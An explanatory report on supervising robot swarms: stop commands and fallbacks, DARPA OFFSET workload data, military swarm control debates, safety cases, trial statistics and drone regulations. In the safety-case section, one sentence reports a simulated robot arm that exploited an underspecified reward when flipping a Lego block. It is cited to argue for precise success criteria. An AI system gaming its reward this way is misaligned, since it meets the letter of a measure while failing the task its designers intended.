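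Neglect benevolence complicates supervision because an anxious operator who sees a swarm behaving oddly is likely to send repeated corrections, which may keep it from settling. But in an emergency there may be no time to wait. A stop command therefore has to work from any state, and engineers should test it on a swarm in the middle of a manoeuvre.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that a single person can. Its evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested swarms of small drones and wheeled robots at army training sites. The final exercise took place in November 2021.

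The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the site, and gave orders such as to survey a building. A central dispatcher program then chose suitable robots, and each robot planned its own route. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that the commander could start in stages. The commander mostly controlled the robots by changing their goals, which required the robots to have a fair amount of autonomy.

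Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, reached that level.

On the day that important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many robots as possible moving, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. After the visitors left, the figure fell to under 5 per cent. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and happened the next day, when the network kept failing and the commander was working with virtual robots.

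Later in that shift, with gusts reaching 28 miles an hour, drones of one model began to fall out of the sky. Colleagues asked the commander to call them back, but the commander couldn't issue the order until the interface was receiving the robots' data again. On another occasion, the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the other commander said. In both cases, the network was a bigger problem than the operator's capacity for attention.

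Workload also rose when the commanders had to select robots one by one. In one shift, the automatic system did not distinguish between real and virtual drones when assigning them, so a commander had to select the virtual ones by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew.

The 3 per cent figure is rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and they replaced the bad readings with random values around the meter's average. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload.

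Other people helped the commander by watching for hazards, changing batteries and running the dispatcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team that divided its work into five roles, including an engineer who monitored the network and the health of individual robots. Both commanders in Adams and colleagues' study had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 103 different robots over the shift, some of them virtual. The largest physical group, with 140 robots, had two commanders.

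The study is good evidence that an expert with a support crew can direct about a hundred robots, some of them virtual, through a prepared plan. The researchers didn't measure how well the commanders did at the different task of noticing when one robot had gone wrong without obvious signs.

### What a stop command has to do

An order to stop has to reach every robot, and any robot that misses it needs a fallback rule. The place where each robot stops also has to be safe.

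Suppose 500 drones each miss 40 per cent of messages at random, the loss rate that Phillips and colleagues measured outdoors. If a stop message is sent once, about 200 drones will not receive it. If it is sent twelve times, the expected number of drones that receive none of the messages is below 0.01. At two messages a second, the twelfth goes out 5.5 seconds after the first, and a drone flying at 5 m/s could travel another 27 m in that time. Repetition also can't help if a drone's radio is broken or jammed.

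After sending a stop command, the operator needs to know which robots haven't stopped. At a drone show in Orlando, two drones missed a change to the show's position, and a display that showed only that the change had been sent would not have revealed this. A reply from each robot is better, but it confirms only that the message arrived. A later position report can show whether the robot obeyed. In Melbourne, the first hold command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones, so the stop button should also apply to the whole group unless the operator chooses otherwise.

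Engineers can add a timer that starts a fallback when a robot has gone too long without the regular signal from the ground. If the 500 drones stop after five missed signals in a row, about three will stop every half-second even when nothing is wrong. If they wait for twenty missed signals, false stops almost disappear, but a drone that has really lost contact flies on for 10 seconds, or 50 m at 5 m/s.

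A rule that robots stop when they lose contact doesn't suit every mission. The OFFSET robots lost contact whenever they went inside a building, so that rule would have stranded them just inside the door. A search robot might instead keep searching for a fixed time and then come out, though a stop command sent in the meantime wouldn't reach it.

The fallback itself depends on the machine and the place:

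| Fallback | Where it can be safe | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the motors | Wheeled robot on clear ground, or gram-scale flyer over a clear floor | One-kilogram drone above people, or any robot that blocks an exit |
| Hover | Still air, with accurate positioning and a charged battery | Strong wind, wrong position data or low battery |
| Land | Clear, dry ground | Water, a road or a crowd |
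| Return to the start | One robot with a clear route | Whole fleet with crossing routes, or people at the launch site |

The San Francisco power cut shows that standing still can be dangerous even for a machine that can't fall. Waymo told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A drone fleet could similarly hover, then land in groups. If 500 drones landed in twenty groups, 30 seconds apart, the last group would need about nine and a half minutes of spare battery, which is more than a fully charged Crazyflie has.

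### Above a crowd and inside a building

A fleet of one-kilogram drones above a crowd and a swarm of gram-scale robots inside a building would need almost opposite kinds of supervision. The claim about the swarm is an inference, because nobody has yet released one in a building.

The crew of a drone show can see the fleet, knows how many drones took off and usually has a clear radio path to them, but may have little time to react. A drone that leaves its flight area 20 m from the audience and heads toward them at 5 m/s reaches them in 4 seconds, so the pilot has that long to notice it, decide what to do and give the right command. No fallback is completely safe once a drone is above people. The crew's most useful decision is how far away the audience has to stand, which it makes before take-off.

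Cutting the power to gram-scale robots in a building would usually be safe, but it would be hard for an operator to know whether it worked. Walls weaken radio signals, and a robot that doesn't respond may be broken, out of range or still moving through a ventilation duct.

Suppose 1,000 robots enter a building and each search finds 90 per cent of those that remain. The first search leaves 100, the second 10 and the third 1. In practice, later searches would probably find a smaller share, because the robots that people missed the first time would tend to be in the places that are hardest to search. If nobody counted the robots on the way in, a search that found none wouldn't show that the building was clear of robots.

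Supervisors would have to do much of their work before release. They could count the robots, close the doors, cover the vents and give each robot only enough energy for ten minutes. A robot that cannot recharge eventually stops without receiving a command, although somebody still has to find it. This safeguard would not work for robots that recharge from light or radio waves.

### Human control of military swarms

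Governments discussing armed swarms face a similar choice between supervising them during use and setting limits beforehand. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in 2020 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes human control as a combination of measures. People can limit a weapon's targets and the area and period of its use, control the environment (for example, by keeping civilians away), and supervise the weapon so that they can intervene.

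As a swarm grows, controlling each robot individually becomes impractical. *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), therefore examines how people can command the group and how tasks can be divided between people and machines.

The main disagreement is over how much of this control must happen while the weapon is operating. A strict view is that a person should approve each use of force. A looser view is that a person should be able to watch and veto it, and the loosest is that limits set before launch can be enough.

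Requiring a person to consider each decision would take many supervisors in a large swarm. If 100 robots each asked for a decision every ten minutes, and a proper decision took 30 seconds, they would generate 50 minutes of work every ten minutes, enough to keep five people busy without a break. A single supervisor would have to make most of the robots wait or approve requests without considering them. This could be a reason to limit the size of armed swarms or to rely on limits set in advance. But the robots would share those limits, so one wrong boundary could cause every robot in the swarm to make errors.

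International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not settled the matter. The treaty's 128 member countries make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement. Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

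The conference ended on 21 November without launching those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and have until 2028 to do it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. The countries have not settled what the instrument will contain or whether it will be legally binding.

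## Showing that a swarm is safe before it is used

Many of the safeguards that work best for small robots must be in place before the robots are released, so somebody has to judge in advance whether they are good enough. In aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, engineers support such judgements with a safety case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The claim might be that a swarm will not block a fire exit, and the evidence might be 1,000 simulated runs in which it didn't. The engineers then have to explain why those runs resemble the real building closely enough to count. A sceptic can challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the simulation left out obstacles such as coats dropped on the floor.

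The best worked example of showing that a swarm is safe uses wheeled robots 25 cm across. Its method should also work for smaller robots, but most of its numbers will not apply to them.

### From a hazard to a number

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted a method for machine-learning systems to robot swarms. Their example is a cloakroom at an event with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots store and fetch jackets in small boxes. The adapted method has six stages, each of which adds a piece to the safety case. Engineers go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

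The first stage is to describe the building, the robots' sensors and the range of their radios, and to list the hazards that the whole group could cause. One hazard is a blocked passage. A single stalled robot hardly matters, but others may stop behind it until nobody can get past.

The second stage turns each hazard into a requirement that someone can measure:

| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
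| Blocked passages | Fewer than 10% of robots outside the delivery area have stood still for over 10 s |
| Hard collisions | Fewer than one a day at over 0.5 m/s when nothing is broken |
| Speed near guests | Below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest |
| Crowding people | The whole swarm comes within 2 m of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 s |
| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |

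Further requirements cover a partly broken swarm. For example, if half the robots lose the motors on half their wheels, the number of robots standing still must rise by less than 10 per cent.

The limit on crowding is well designed because it applies to the whole swarm. A limit for each robot would let the total number of close approaches grow with every robot added. Other requirements are less successful. One allows hard collisions to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. To detect this, engineers would need to record about 8 million collisions with the fault and 8 million without it. At less than one collision a day, that would take over 20,000 years. The team also set a limit of fewer than two hard collisions a day in a faulty swarm, which is much easier to check.

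In the third stage, engineers decide which faults, floors and layouts the tests must include and what counts as success. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. The simulated arm that flipped a Lego block exploited a reward that lacked this kind of detail. Engineers also limit the information available to each robot, so that a design can't depend on anything real robots wouldn't have.

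In the fourth stage, engineers produce the robots' rules, which they may write by hand, copy from nature or evolve. In the fifth, they check those rules against each safety requirement, using a method that suits the requirement. The effects of a broken wheel are best tested in a physical or simulated trial because they are hard to describe mathematically, but a probability model can estimate how long robots stand still. In the sixth stage, engineers load the rules onto the real robots, log how reality may differ from the tests, and run trials in a closed storage area where they can shut down the whole swarm.

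Operators could keep measuring the same quantities in daily use, such as the share of robots standing still and their speed near guests. But the six stages end with the trials, so none covers a swarm that has been working in a cloakroom for months, with worn motors and rearranged furniture. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not applied the whole process to a single swarm, and that it does not yet cover robots that learn.

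### Robots at the fire exit

A follow-up study, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested one of the requirements, that robots stay out of a zone of 85 by 185 cm beside a fire exit. Five robots searched at random for three carriers in an arena 3.7 m square, and their program did not include the exit's location. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with physical robots, each lasting 200 seconds. Robots entered the zone in both simulators and in the physical trials.

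| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the buffer around it | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s |

The detailed simulator ran the same program as the robots, but the physical robots took 1.6, 2.6 and 4 times as long. Because these factors differ, an engineer couldn't correct the simulated times by multiplying them all by one number. Five physical trials are too few to show how much of the gap is chance. The tracking cameras also lost sight of robots that drove under carriers, once for 22.8 seconds.

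The researchers also built a mathematical model of the swarm and used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model. It found a route into the forbidden zone within 11 time steps. It also showed that the robots spent more time avoiding things than searching and carrying, so they could end up dodging one another indefinitely. But the model's probabilities came from the two simulators, so any error in how a simulator represented turning or skidding would also be in the model. Agreement between the model and the simulators is therefore weaker support than it looks.

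The team proposes putting a radio beacon at the exit and having the robots avoid it. This would strengthen the safety case but add a part that can fail.

### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a swarm has a probability p of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

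(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This formula gives the best-case bound of 2 per cent for the 140 forced collisions in the outdoor drone tests.

Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million, or more than 8,000 years at one trial a day. The swarm also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the engineers then need about 4,700 trials in total. If they fix the fault instead, they have changed the swarm and have to argue that the earlier results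 still apply.

Adding simulated trials to physical ones increases n, but the resulting bound then depends on the simulator's assumptions. If all 1,015 cloakroom trials had been clean, 3/n would give a bound of 0.3 per cent, while the five physical trials alone would give 45 per cent (from the exact formula, since 3/n is inaccurate for small n). The simple simulator assumed that robots recognised every object perfectly and that carriers vanished once delivered, and running it a million more times would not have tested either assumption.

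Laboratory and field trials differ in a similar way, since a laboratory has a level floor and no visitors, while a greenhouse has draughts from its vents. A good safety argument therefore uses each kind of evidence for a different purpose. Engineers can run thousands of simulations to find the layouts and faults that look worst, then use their few physical trials to test those. If the physical results fall outside the simulator's predicted range, they should correct the simulator before relying on its other results.

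Proofs can reduce the number of trials needed, because a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. In March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania announced a three-year project with Carnegie Mellon University and the National University of Singapore to build safety guarantees into the algorithms that control large groups of robots. *A New Swarm AI Project Takes on Safety at Scale* (Pappas, 2026) describes drones that fit in the palm of a hand. The researchers plan to build physical limits and safety rules into neural networks instead of training the networks to learn them from data. Carnegie Mellon will focus on large physical demonstrations.

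The project studies teams that compete against other teams, such as 300 robots against 1,000, and each robot has to infer what the others intend. This makes safety harder to guarantee. A proof that two cooperating robots never collide can assume that both will brake, but an opponent may not. HTX, Singapore's Home Team science agency, is sponsoring the work, and ST Engineering, a defence and technology company, is a partner. The announcement describes the project's aims but includes no results.

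### Ten questions and a greenhouse

A safety case can cover collisions thoroughly and still omit a hazard that nobody thought to list. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, propose ten questions for engineers to answer before releasing a swarm. The first four are whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether someone can analyse failures, and whether users can stop unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, with one question on each for a single robot and one for the whole swarm.

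Hunt and Hauert's example is an imaginary swarm of 100 floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. One robot with a noisy sensor might flash the wrong colour and alarm people nearby. The whole swarm might change how birds feed, or damage boats by gathering in one spot. Answers to the checklist's questions can conflict. The operator's stop command sends every robot to one part of the harbour for collection, but another safeguard is meant to prevent dense crowds of robots. Hunt and Hauert intend some overlap between questions, which helps expose conflicts like this one. The checklist doesn't define a passing answer, so engineers can use it to find hazards but not to show that they have dealt with them.

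In a hypothetical example, a swarm of 1,000 robots pollinates tomatoes in a greenhouse. Each robot weighs 2.5 g, roughly what the 1.29 g flapping robot would weigh with a battery and power electronics.

**Contact with people and animals.** For people, the main worry is still a robot hitting an eye. The grower could run the swarm only when the greenhouse is empty and require every robot to land within ten seconds of a door opening. This is easy to test because a single robot still in the air counts as a failure. Animals are harder to protect. Hunt and Hauert would make their harbour robots too large for birds and fish to swallow, but a 2.5 g robot is too small for that. Mesh over the vents would keep the robots in and most birds out. If the grower also uses bumblebees, a trial could compare the bees' visits to flowers in compartments with and without robots.

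If one robot fails to return each day, 200 will be missing after a 200-day season, and some may end up in the crop. A charging rack with one numbered socket per robot would show every evening which ones were missing, but not where they were.

Two separate searches can help with that. Suppose 60 sockets are empty. One worker finds 40 robots, marks their positions and leaves them in place. A second worker, who doesn't know those positions, finds 30 robots, of which 24 are ones the first had found. The second worker therefore found 24 of the first worker's 40, or 60 per cent. If 30 robots are 60 per cent of those present, the greenhouse contains about

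40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the workers found 46, so about four are still hidden, and about ten of the missing 60 have probably left the building through a vent or in a crate of tomatoes. The estimate assumes that every robot is equally easy to find. Both workers miss robots deep in the foliage, so probably more are still inside than estimated and fewer have left. Bright colours would make the robots easier to find in both searches. Hunt and Hauert suggest that future robots could be biodegradable, but an ordinary battery would remain.

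**Batteries.** If each of the 1,000 robots carries 1 g of lithium battery at a typical 150 watt-hours per kilogram, the swarm stores about 150 watt-hours, roughly as much as three laptops. The fire risk is small while the robots are spread over a greenhouse, but every evening all their batteries charge in one rack. The rack needs gaps between sockets and a temperature alarm, and it should stand away from anything that burns. It also shouldn't charge a robot that has been crushed or soaked.

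**Privacy and responsibility.** Hunt and Hauert recommend a "black box" that records what the robots sensed and did, either onboard or through external cameras. Robots this small can store only seconds of flight data, so a greenhouse operator would probably use fixed cameras, which would also film the workers. Recording only while the swarm is flying would avoid most of that filming if the greenhouse is empty at those times.

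The recordings might show that a robot hit someone but not who was responsible. One company may have built the robots and another written their rules, while the grower chose how many to release. The safety case should name the person who can stop the swarm, the person who counts the robots when they return at night, and the company that investigates faults in the shared software.

### Rules written for one machine

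A greenhouse owner could follow every published robot safety standard without testing how a swarm behaves as a group. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that ISO 13482, for service robots, and ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, for industrial robots, cover individual robots but not behaviour that emerges in a swarm. TII lists two more standards written for individual drones, ASTM F38 and ISO 21384-3.

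In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small commercial drones apply outdoors, so they would cover an orchard but not a closed greenhouse. Their official text, eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), defines a small unmanned aircraft as one weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg), with no lower limit, so even a 1 g flying robot counts. Nobody may pilot more than one such aircraft at a time, and Rupprecht Law, a law firm specialising in drones, quotes FAA guidance that automation doesn't change this.

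A pilot who wants to fly several drones at once needs a waiver. FAA's *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver* gives light shows and farm surveys as examples where automation and monitoring may reduce the risk enough. The applicant describes the drones, the place and the operation, and answers safety questions for each rule to be waived. This amounts to a small safety case, although software can draft the answers from the first 150 pages of the applicant's own description, leaving the applicant to review them. The FAA reads only the relevant excerpts of an operations manual and does not approve the manual. It recommends applying at least 90 days ahead, which is too early for anyone to foresee a mistake made on the night, such as the misplaced show centre at Orlando.

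Other parts of the rules are poorly suited to tiny robots. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight, well enough to tell its tilt and heading. A person with normal eyesight can see a 4 cm robot as a dot from about 140 m away, but would probably have to be within about 15 m to see its tilt. At night, each aircraft needs a flashing light visible from three miles away. Pilots can apply for waivers from both rules.

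A separate set of rules, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the draft would require a permit for lower-risk work such as farming and a stricter certificate for larger fleets, and the FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that operators would need approval for the area and would have to fly from controlled sites. Tying the kind of approval to fleet size would be an improvement, but with case-by-case decisions, a designer can't know in advance what they must demonstrate about a swarm of 1,000.

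The European Union's drone regulation, 2019/947, sorts flights by risk. Low-risk flights with a drone under 25 kg need no advance permission if the pilot keeps it in sight, below 120 m and away from crowds. For riskier flights, the operator normally submits a risk assessment, often using a method called SORA. As adopted, the regulation required operators of low-risk flights to register if a drone weighed 250 g or more, could strike a person with over 80 joules of energy, or carried a sensor able to capture personal data (toys were exempt from the last condition). These conditions apply to each drone separately, so a swarm of 10,000 robots weighing 1 g each, without cameras, meets none of them. Adding a camera triggers registration at any weight, which is sensible for a machine whose main danger is to privacy.

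The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from January 2027. It covers wheeled swarms more clearly than flying ones, because it excludes means of transport by air. An independent body must assess any machine whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and records of safety-related decisions must be available for a year. For a gram-scale robot, those records would have to be stored off the robot.

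A swarm can fall outside the self-evolving category and still behave in ways its makers didn't expect. Robots that follow fixed, handwritten rules and learn nothing can still jam when the owner adds a tenth robot to a group of nine. AERoS treats interaction between robots, rather than learning, as the source of unexpected behaviour. The regulation sets requirements for machines that learn, but no equivalent requirements for interaction.

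The US limits on injury also apply to one aircraft at a time. In one category of flights over people, an impact may do no more harm than a rigid object delivering 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). A 0.99 kg show drone falling 30 m carries over eight times that energy, while a 1.29 g robot falling the same distance carries about a ninetieth of the limit. The limit is almost irrelevant to the small robot, because the likely harms come from hundreds of robots in a duct, a crop or a lake.

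Part 107 requires pilots to report accidents within ten days, but only those that seriously injure someone, knock someone unconscious or do more than $500 of damage to property other than the aircraft. An orchard operator who lost a hundred robots a day in the grass would usually have nothing to report.
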